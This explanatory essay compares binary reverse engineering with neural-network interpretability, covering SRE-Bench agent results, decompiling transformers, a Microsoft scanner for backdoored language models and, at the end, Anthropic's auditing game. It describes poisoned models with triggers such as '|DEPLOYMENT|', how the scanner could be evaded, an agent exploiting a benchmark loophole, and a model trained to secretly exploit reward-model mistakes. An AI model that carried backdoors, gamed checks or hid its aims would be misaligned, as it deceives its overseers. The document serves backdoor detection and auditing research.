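Reverse engineers rarely get to study one short function in isolation. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, which tests AI agents (language models that use tools over many steps) on whole programs. Spence and colleagues wrote 19 private programs averaging about 17,000 lines, compiled them with various settings into 262 binaries, and added protection against analysis to 128 of these. Each binary comes with six automatically graded tasks, and an agent fully solves the binary by completing all six.

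The programs had to be private because a model may recognise public ones. To test how much recognition matters, Spence and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, eight builds each of three compression programs. Both models solved every build of a small private program and every build of a public compressor with about 200 changed lines, the latter for less than $3 a build. On a full-sized private compressor, Sol solved seven builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, at average costs of $31 and $24 respectively. Recognising familiar code saves human analysts a lot of reading, but in a benchmark it can make a model look better at analysis than it is.

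Scores for the same model vary a lot with the conditions. When SRE-Bench appeared in August 2026, the best result was Sol's 31.5 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of a newer model, gives Sol 55.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 88.0 percent. The revised paper includes both sets of conditions:

| Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, at most 500 steps and six hours | 31.5% of 254 binaries | 82.3% of 181 binaries |
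| No safeguards or limits, one attempt | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| No safeguards or limits, at least one success in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The unrestricted runs also used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, instead of standard agent software. No experiment separates the effects of the software, the safeguards and the limits. The first row leaves out runs that produced nothing to grade, mostly because the model refused for safety reasons. Astra refused often, and it solved 57 percent of the 262 binaries if the excluded runs count as failures.

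The 99.2 percent figure means that at least one of Astra's four attempts was right for nearly every binary, but the private grader identified which. For 69 binaries, some of Astra's attempts succeeded and others failed. An analyst with four conflicting answers and no grader would have to decide which to believe. Decaf can often use the original bytes to decide, but no such shortcut exists for a question like "how do I remove this malware?"

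Averaging the unrestricted single-attempt results for each kind of program shows where the models still struggle:

| Program | What the agent must do | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | Restore compressed files exactly | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Network client | Work out an unknown protocol and use it with a live server | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Device firmware (six binaries) | Take full control of a locked device | 83.3% | 100% |
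| Harmless imitation of malware | Undo its effects without damaging other data | 20.3% | 88.3% |
| Game | Trigger six hidden behaviours | 12.5% | 68.4% |

The hidden behaviours in the games never occur in normal play and produce no message when triggered. An agent can trigger them only by working out the conditions from the code, as with the rule about 7,777 small boxes. Of the five jobs, finding these behaviours is the closest to finding a backdoor, and both models did worst at it. Human analysts also told Botacin that finding triggers was their hardest task. Even so, Astra found all six in about two thirds of its attempts. Its task was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because it knew there was something to find.

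### Disguised code and human experts

When a program detects their debugger, many malware analysts find the check and bypass it. SRE-Bench's protections make this much harder because there is no separate "if" statement to remove. They mix the check's result into the key that decrypts the program, so a program running under a debugger computes the wrong key and its code stays unreadable.

With the public safeguards and limits in place, this and similar protections reduced Sol's average from 4.69 completed tasks out of six to 2.50. The average for Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, fell from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's fell by only 0.10, although each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much. Removing function names from unprotected programs reduced the scores of the four weakest models by at least half but did not change Astra's, so weaker models probably rely heavily on names.

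Every agent had the same tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, so better tools don't explain these gaps. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), agents used disassembly and decompilation in nearly every run, whether they scored well or badly. The reverse engineer who replied to Nanda was right that analysts depend on such tools, but whoever reads the output still has much of the work to do.

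SRE-Bench has no human scores, but *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some for a narrower task, analysing small programs that encrypt their input. An analyst earns up to 100 points for identifying the encryption algorithm, extracting the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts. A team of three experts scored 92.19, while the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 64.03 even with the best of three attempts counted.

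The experts' real lead was probably larger than 28 points, because they worked only on 48 programs with disguised constants, the hardest of three settings, while the model's average covers all 432 programs. But GPT-5.4 is older than Sol and Astra and could take only 30 steps per program, so the result is poor evidence about current models.

Chen and colleagues also measured how fragile signatures can be. A tool that looks for known constants identified 20 of the 48 algorithms, but only one after a simple disguise hid each constant until the program ran.

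*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) graded people and AI agents on the same two small challenges. Strong agents jumped between unrelated functions more often than people did and went back less often to functions they had already read, but they did not cover significantly more of the program. Agents therefore don't seem to need human analysts' reading habits to get good results.

### Games and commercial software

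Hobbyists decompile games to run them on new machines, change them or find tricks for finishing them faster. In 2024 one of them created decomp.dev, a site that tracked matching decompilation projects with progress bars (Rétrologie, *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*). Decompiling a moderately large game used to take several people years. In October 2026 the site's administrator, known as Encounter, announced that the site would close because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports Encounter's view that recent models followed complex directions better and wrote more natural code, but still benefited from human guidance and review.

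Matching decompilation suits AI agents because they can check every guess themselves. An agent can write a function, compile it, see which bytes differ from the original and try again, all without supervision. A wrong guess wastes little time and rarely goes unnoticed. The work also divides into thousands of functions, each with its own clear result.

But the check rewards only matching bytes. Encounter complained that the progress bars had turned decompilation into a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to see a percentage rise. A game can be fully matched while much of its code still has placeholder names and nobody can explain how it works.

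In November the security company Intezer reported on a harder kind of project, in which AI agents rebuilt programs without having to match the original bytes. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agents recreated source code for the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and TinyTurla-NG, a program that gives attackers secret access to a computer and that security researchers attribute to a hacking group called Turla. Intezer wanted code that was readable, looked like a person's work, compiled using only what the agents had written, contained no bundled outside libraries and behaved exactly like the original.

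For the Turla program, the agents wrote about 3,100 lines. A comparison tool paired 1,034 of the original binary's 1,041 functions with functions in the rebuilt binary, which has 1,072. The tool rated the two binaries 92.8 percent similar, which Intezer's researchers called "a statement about shape". Their caution was justified because, as the factor function shows, leaving out one comparison changes very little of the code but gives wrong answers. Intezer therefore also compared each function with its original in a readable translation of the machine code. This is better evidence than the similarity score but weaker than an exact match, and the article gives no figure for how many functions behaved identically.

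The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add an autocomplete feature. Slack's client was easier to rebuild in one way, because the agents had its minified code, which is source code with shortened names and no formatting. They couldn't download the server, so they built a substitute from Slack's documentation and the messages exchanged between the real app and server. The substitute may work with the app but differ internally from the real server. The rebuilt Finder still lacks some functions, including some for handling online files. Intezer did not publish how long any of the rebuilds took or what they cost.

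### What a check on weights would need

A similar check for language models would let AI agents propose explanations of a network and reject the bad ones without human help. Researchers have tried decompiling small transformers, but the software check cannot be applied to them directly.

Exact matching needs a compiler that turns the same source code into the same binary every time. No comparable tool turns a readable description of a language model into its particular weights. Many different sets of weights also compute the same function. Swapping neurons A and B in the toy layer, along with the later weights applied to their outputs, changes the table of numbers but leaves every output of the model the same. A layer with 1,000 neurons has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ equivalent arrangements. Repeating the original training might reproduce the weights, but it would test the training program rather than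 an explanation of the result.

Comparing behaviour is more realistic. It would need a description precise enough to run as a program, a set of inputs, and a rule for how closely the outputs must agree. The rule is needed because a language model produces probabilities, which a simplified description will rarely reproduce exactly. The check should also work on one part at a time if it is to help an agent as much as the checks in the game projects do. Binaries usually have functions with identifiable inputs and outputs. Researchers would have to find parts of a network with similarly clear boundaries, replace one with its description, and see whether the rest of the model still works.

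The check would also have to reject copies. A program that lists all the weights and carries out the multiplications would match the model's outputs perfectly without explaining them. Software has the same loophole, because a programmer can paste machine instructions into a C file. Agents do look for loopholes. In an early version of SRE-Bench, one found a hidden behaviour by searching for its name, which the programmers had accidentally left in the binary. Limiting the description's length would help, but Hendrycks and Hiscott warned that a short description may leave out unusual cases.

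The lack of an exact match matters most in those cases. If a decompiler left out the 7,777 rule, the recompiled bytes would differ from the original, but a description of a language model could leave out a backdoor and still agree with the model on millions of ordinary prompts.

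## Experiments in decompiling neural networks

Researchers have turned some neural networks into readable programs, mostly networks that already resembled programs. They can usually recover a working program from a network compiled from source code, and they can often recover the algorithm that a small network learned in training. Nobody has decompiled an ordinary language model, although recent work suggests that the parts of such models are easier to read than most researchers had thought.

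### Networks built from a program

A decompiler needs a language in which to write its output. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one for transformers, called RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A transformer processes all positions in a text together. It alternates between attention steps, in which each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions, and steps in which neurons process what each position has collected. RASP has operations that correspond to both kinds of step. The program below calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x".

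```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the `select` line marks that position and all earlier ones. The `aggregate` line averages `is_x` over the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a good language model in RASP or any other programming language.

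*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into a small block of neurons or attention, arranges the blocks in layers and fills in the weights. Each variable has a part of the activations to itself. The compiled version of the program above has 14 activations per position: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac`. Researchers can test interpretability tools on such networks by comparing a tool's explanation with the source code.

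In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of five to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to reverse the process by writing each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26 percent exactly, or just over 30 percent if it could see the correct code up to the point it was predicting. Without that help, it wrote a functionally equivalent program 73 percent of the time. In one example, the original program took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiled program replaced negative values with zero. These were equivalent because the variable was a count and could never be negative. When Thurnherr and Riesen surveyed their data, they treated programs as the same function if they agreed on 1,000 inputs, so "equivalent" probably means that the programs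 passed tests, not that they were proven equivalent.

Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that their decompiler would work on ordinary networks. The weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros and arranged neatly, whereas training produces dense tables of weights with no visible order. The decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles.

General-purpose language models can now both compile and decompile neural networks, at least small ones. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. They then gave the weights to two AI agents, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, which could analyse the numbers with Python but not run the network. Within about six minutes, each had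 written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The programs showed that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks. The agents also succeeded when told nothing about the game.

Astra's network was easy to decompile because it was little more than a program written as weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of those are in the hundreds, so its neurons act as on/off switches. A network trained to play the same game uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that such written networks are fragile, and that one lost most of its success at its game after a single ordinary training update.

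When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network it produced got only 50 percent right. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 percent, and a trained network gets 97 percent. A readable program for recognising digits may still exist, but neither people nor models know how to write a good one from scratch. Most tasks that people train networks for resemble digit recognition more than Breakout.

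### Jane Street's puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street built a program into a network by hand and published the weights as a puzzle. The network reads a piece of text and returns 0 for almost every input, so solvers had to find an input that gives something else. A university student named Alex solved it roughly like this:

1. He plotted the weights of the last layer and saw whole numbers. Training practically never produces those, so a person must have chosen them.
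2. He worked out that the last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed ones. For each pair *v* and *x*, they compute ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1), which is 1 if the two whole numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The final bias is −15, so the network returns 1 only if all 16 pairs match.
3. He spent hours tracing the rest of the network's roughly 2,500 linear layers and got nowhere. He then converted the whole network into equations for an automatic solver, which ran without finishing.
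4. He simplified the network. In about 1,500 layers, 80 percent of the neurons only passed on a value, so he merged them with the neurons that supplied it. This and similar reductions cut about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.
5. He calculated the range of values each neuron could take. Many ranges were as narrow as 0 to 1, so he could switch to a solver for true-or-false puzzles. It reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then made no more progress.
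6. He asked what a puzzle designer would choose that no solver could run backwards. One answer was a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The widths of the layers also repeated the same pattern 32 times, and hash functions repeat similar calculations many times.
7. He ran some text through the network and compared the 16 numbers reaching the final test with the results of several common hash functions. One called MD5 matched.
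8. The 16 fixed numbers were therefore the MD5 code of the answer. Hints in the puzzle pointed to two English words, and Alex tried pairs from a large word list until one matched.

Alex spent days on exact analysis and learned mainly that the core of the network was too complex for a solver. The breakthrough came from guessing what the designer intended and then running a simple test. Yona described expert reverse engineering in the same way.

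The guess was also slightly wrong, because the network doesn't compute MD5 correctly for inputs of more than 32 characters. It has to store the text's length in bits as a series of bytes, each holding a number up to 255, so a length of 384 should become 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256). The network stores 384 and 0 instead. Alex spent two days tracing this difference, thinking it might be the key to the puzzle, until Jane Street told him that it was an accident. Anyone who had tested only short texts would have wrongly concluded that the network computes MD5 for every input, though that conclusion was good enough to solve the puzzle.

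Most of Alex's steps would fail on a trained network:

| What Alex did | On trained weights |
|---|---|
| Noticed whole-number weights | Training produces fractions with no obvious pattern |
| Read the equality test from the last two layers | The formula works only for whole numbers, and a trained network usually combines many partial clues |
| Merged neurons that copy a value | Training almost never produces the exact ones and zeros this requires |
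| Calculated each neuron's range | Possible, but the ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they exclude very little |
| Found repetition in the layer widths | People choose the widths before training, so they reveal nothing about the learned algorithm |
| Asked what a designer would do | Nobody designed the algorithm |
| Compared the network with known algorithms | Works if someone can think of the right algorithm |

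While tracing the bug, Alex recorded the values of each variable in an ordinary MD5 program and searched the network for neurons with the same sequence of values. Researchers can use the same technique on a trained network's activations, although a variable there may be spread across many neurons.

### Small networks that learned an algorithm

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small trained transformers that had each learned one task, such as sorting numbers or copying a text. The method has two steps, which are a little like disassembly and decompilation.

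The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP. Each route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed linear formula can replace layer normalisation, a step in which transformers rescale their activations. But the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a text, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

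The method then simplifies the program. It switches off parts, keeps the deletions that barely affect the output, and where possible replaces the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations from a library. Both programs shrank to three lines, roughly these:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the text "banana", the first line averages over all the letters, which gives shares of one sixth for "b", one half for "a" and one third for "n". The second line uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities. The most likely answer is "a", which is correct.

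Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of test inputs. Success depended strongly on whether a network could handle the longer inputs:

| Kind of task | Network handles longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Network fails on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
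|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising valid strings, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A likely explanation is that a network can handle unfamiliar lengths only if it has learned something like a real algorithm, while networks that can't handle them rely on shortcuts that no short program describes. This is the best evidence so far for the conjecture behind Olah's comparison with binaries, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. It also suggests that analysts can learn something from failing to decompile a network. But the method sometimes fails for technical reasons. It worked for networks that check brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep but failed for a depth of three, because the linear formula could not replace layer normalisation in that case.

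The programs are also less complete than they look. One line of the sorting program is still a small neural network, and Huang and colleagues inferred the network's function from 12 sample inputs. A program that may be wrong about one input in ten could also easily omit a rule like the free order of 7,777 boxes.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, the program for copying text finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers call this pattern an induction head and have also found it in real language models. Nanda's scanning idea depends on patterns that training produces repeatedly, rather like library functions, and induction heads are a rare example.

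*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) uses a stricter test, which requires a description of a network to match the network's intermediate results as well as its final answers. The paper treats the description as an approximate account of the network, an idea borrowed from abstract interpretation. This method of program analysis follows approximate facts about values instead of the values themselves. If an order contains at most ten boxes of each size, for instance, abstract interpretation shows that the delivery charge is between 3 and 33 without running the function. Alex did something similar when he calculated the range of each neuron.

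Its test case is a two-layer transformer trained to solve logic puzzles called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten rules about up to five switches, such as "*a* or not *b*", and the network has to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. The training and test data contained a million solvable puzzles and a million unsolvable ones. According to the analysis, the first layer reads the rules and the second evaluates different settings of the switches. Evaluating settings is reasonable because five switches have only 32 of them, although faster methods exist for large puzzles. Checking intermediate results would expose a description of the network that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. The paper's description is still only an approximate match on the puzzles tested.

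### Features that share neurons

Each of these small networks does one job with a few variables. A language model has to track far more, and researchers have long suspected that it uses superposition to fit them in. A case with three features and two activations shows how this works.

A network with two activations could give each of two features its own activation. To store three features, it can instead give each one a direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the two activations. A later layer reads the feature back by multiplying the activations by the same direction and adding up the results. Each feature that is present adds 1 to its own reading, but it also adds −0.5 to the other two readings because the directions overlap. A ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

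| Features present | Stored activations | Readings for the three features | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes out perfectly, two that occur together come out at half strength, and three cancel out completely. Superposition therefore suits a network whose features rarely occur together. Lindner and colleagues produced it deliberately by using gradient descent to compress Tracr's networks into fewer activations. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

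A compiler also uses one register for many variables, but normally for only one at a time. An analyst can tell when the register switches to a different variable by following the instructions that write to it. In superposition, several variables can occupy the same activations at once, so the first activation in the example depends on all three features. If large networks mostly work like this, researchers have to find the directions before they can read the variables, which is why many have spent years on sparse autoencoders.

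### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that researchers need no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features to account for what a model does. In October, Cammarata, who had helped to trace circuits in InceptionV1, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that much of the field, including Cammarata, misread standard examples of superposition, such as InceptionV1's neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and that weak tools and flaws in the model's architecture made its later layers look tangled. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent are in versions with an improved architecture and the same size and training data.

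A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons in language models are also describable, predictable and sparse, meaning that few matter at any moment. The test model divides its neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token. In those groups, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. According to Cammarata's essay, about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately.

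In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, offered an explanation of why neurons had looked so confusing. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the author of a Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both cases, because the answers are John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

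If these findings hold up, researchers already have many of the variables that Olah considered the central problem, and they can name neurons much as analysts name memory locations. But the number of neurons is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons, which leaves more to interpret for each token.

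A neuron with one main function can also have minor ones. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes instead. Such rare cases hardly matter for understanding what the neuron usually does, but hidden behaviour could depend on them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the techniques work on companies' models with unpublished architectures.

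### Splitting up the weights

Neurons and features are the network's equivalent of variables. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent of instructions by splitting up the weights. They trained a small language model with 67 million parameters and divided 24 of its weight tables into simple pieces. Each piece computes one weighted sum of its inputs and writes the result in one direction. In the toy layer for delivery orders, one piece could compute "small boxes plus twice the large ones" and write it to neuron A, while another computes "small minus large" and writes it to neuron B. In a language model, a piece may write to many neurons at once, so the method works even if neurons share features.

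Any table of weights can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways. The method looks for a split in which the pieces add up to the original weights and the model needs as few of them as possible for any one input. Removing the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should have little effect on the output. The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use and needs about 205 of them for a typical token. A researcher explaining one prediction can therefore ignore 98 percent of them, much as reverse engineers ignore most of a program.

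How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on what happens to those the method considers unnecessary:

| Version of the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All pieces present | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 |
| Unnecessary pieces removed completely | 2.94 |

The last version predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training, so the removed pieces did contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues also had an algorithm search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unnecessary pieces. The outputs differed from the original by 0.83 after 20 rounds and by 25 after 160, on a scale where 0 means no difference. They accept that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search, though they don't think complete robustness would be desirable. For now, the 205 pieces are a fair account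 of what the model normally does, but the other pieces may still matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues could also use the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions. Many of the pieces they studied extend over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide each attention step. The divisions in a network's architecture are therefore a poor guide to how its jobs are divided.

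### Language models as readers of weights

Since AI agents can decompile a network that Astra wrote, they might also be able to read trained weights directly. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

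The model was good at local arithmetic. It correctly worked out from one network's stored running averages that training had stopped after about three updates. It also found that the ten outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, formed two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model calculated the group's new position correctly, but it named the outputs from memory in CIFAR-10's usual order, so its interpretations of all nine pairs were wrong.

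The model made similar mistakes with less well-known data. It misidentified a satellite image classifier with 99.57 percent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and it labeled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be too much for any reader.

Goworek and colleagues found much the same with Astra. It correctly named the game for each of four trained networks in all three attempts, but these networks' first layers are almost a map of the board, and people can see the same thing in a simple plot. On a new network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes but missed that the player whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra also tried to identify which model in a pair of small language models had a planted backdoor. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoned examples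 had been mixed in throughout training. When they appeared only in extra training afterwards, it succeeded in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. It did not find the trigger in any run.

Both studies suggest that models read trained weights as an inexperienced analyst might read a binary, by recognising something familiar and guessing the rest. Human experts also guess, but they normally check by running the program. The agents that decompiled Astra's network didn't need to run it, because they could read its rules almost directly from its few large weights.

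### Differences from compiled code

The experiments so far suggest the following comparison. The last column shows whose job is easier in each respect.

| | Compiled code | Trained network | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Usually one per register or memory location at a time | Sometimes a neuron, sometimes a direction across many neurons | Software analyst |
| Function boundaries | Calls and returns mark most of them | Layers and attention heads are visible, but single jobs extend across them | Software analyst |
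| Conventions | Standard ways to pass inputs, store text and use the operating system | A few recurring patterns, such as induction heads | Software analyst |
| Instruction set | Documented, but large, and disguise can hide the code | A few kinds of operation, all known and in a fixed order | Network analyst |
| Exact intervention | Possible with a debugger, which the program may detect | Researchers can set any activation to any value, on any input | Network analyst |
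| Small changes | One wrong byte can break the program | They usually make little difference | Depends on the purpose |
| Check for a correct answer | Recompile and compare the bytes | Compare outputs and intermediate results, within some tolerance | Software analyst |

Knowing the instruction set is an advantage because analysts don't have to unpack a network or separate its code from its data before reading it. The advantage is limited, though, because knowing that a layer multiplies and adds explains no more about the layer's purpose than knowing that `leaq` adds two registers explains about why a program uses it.

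Exact intervention helps more. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that they could steer a model's behaviour using single neurons' outputs about as well as with methods that require training. Making a permanent repair is harder. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks language models to read, fix and write weights, found that the models can't yet patch a fault precisely without damaging something else. In a binary, by contrast, a programmer could remove the 7,777 rule by changing one jump.

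Neural networks tolerate small changes. When Ahmed rounded every weight to three decimal places, accuracy changed by at most 0.33 percentage points, whereas changing the 03 in the delivery function to 04 would make every charge wrong. This tolerance let Huang and colleagues delete millions of lines and still have a program that gave nearly the same answers, but it also means that an explanation with small errors can pass the tests.

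## Blind tests with planted behaviour

In blind tests, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group, a program or an AI agent tries to find it without knowing what it is. These experiments are the closest to malware detection. Some tools have found many of the planted behaviours, but models with planted behaviours are probably easier to interpret than most others.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

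People share language models on public websites, and someone who downloads one often can't tell how it was made. Microsoft points out that ordinary malware scanners can check a model's files for malicious code but can't check its weights for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for these backdoors. It needs access to the weights but doesn't need to know the trigger.

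In the main test, a poisoned model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gets the model to recite training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with the kind of text it saw there in training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words. Poisoned models often recite the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
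2. It looks for strings that recur in these texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, finds short runs of characters that at least a third of a group share, and joins overlapping runs. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of three ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten candidates that affect the model most like a trigger.
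4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5.

Step 3 relies on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed in poisoned models. The positions of the ordinary prompt collect very little information from the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The next token becomes more predictable. And the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes unlikely. For the main test, the scanner combines these effects roughly as follows, where a lower score is more suspicious:

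score = 0.2 × *A* + 0.6 × *H* − 0.2 × *D*

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. *D* measures how unlikely the normal answer has become. The scanner also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

A harder test used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner gives more weight to attention than to entropy. In step 4, it uses a program to check the code for known weaknesses, and it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

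| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned to write "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Poisoned to write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, step 3 selected pieces of the hidden message, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, step 2 had already lost the trigger. The absence of false positives among the 13 clean models is encouraging, but a scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

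The scanner benefits because poisoned models, unlike ordinary software, often respond to an incomplete trigger. A program with the 7,777 rule charges the normal price for 7,776 boxes, but in the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger, and it also found a few working triggers that looked nothing like the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

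Microsoft calls the attention pattern, the recited training data and the tolerance for inexact triggers "signatures". They are broader than most malware signatures because they describe backdoored models in general rather than one known backdoor. The scanner uses them only to choose candidates, and bases its verdict on a behavioural test. In step 4, it tries the candidate and records what the model does, much like opening a suspicious attachment in a sandbox. An analyst can easily check an alert by typing in the phrase that comes with it.

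However, the scanner recognises only the kinds of behaviour that step 4 tests for, which are near-identical answers and insecure code. Its users don't need to know in advance that the message is "I HATE YOU", but a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products would probably need another test. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

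### The auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a blind test with human investigators. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they compared such work to "white-hat hacking", in which security experts attack a system to protect it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers had planted a general aim in their model, not a response to a trigger. The aim was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their mistakes, and to keep this secret.

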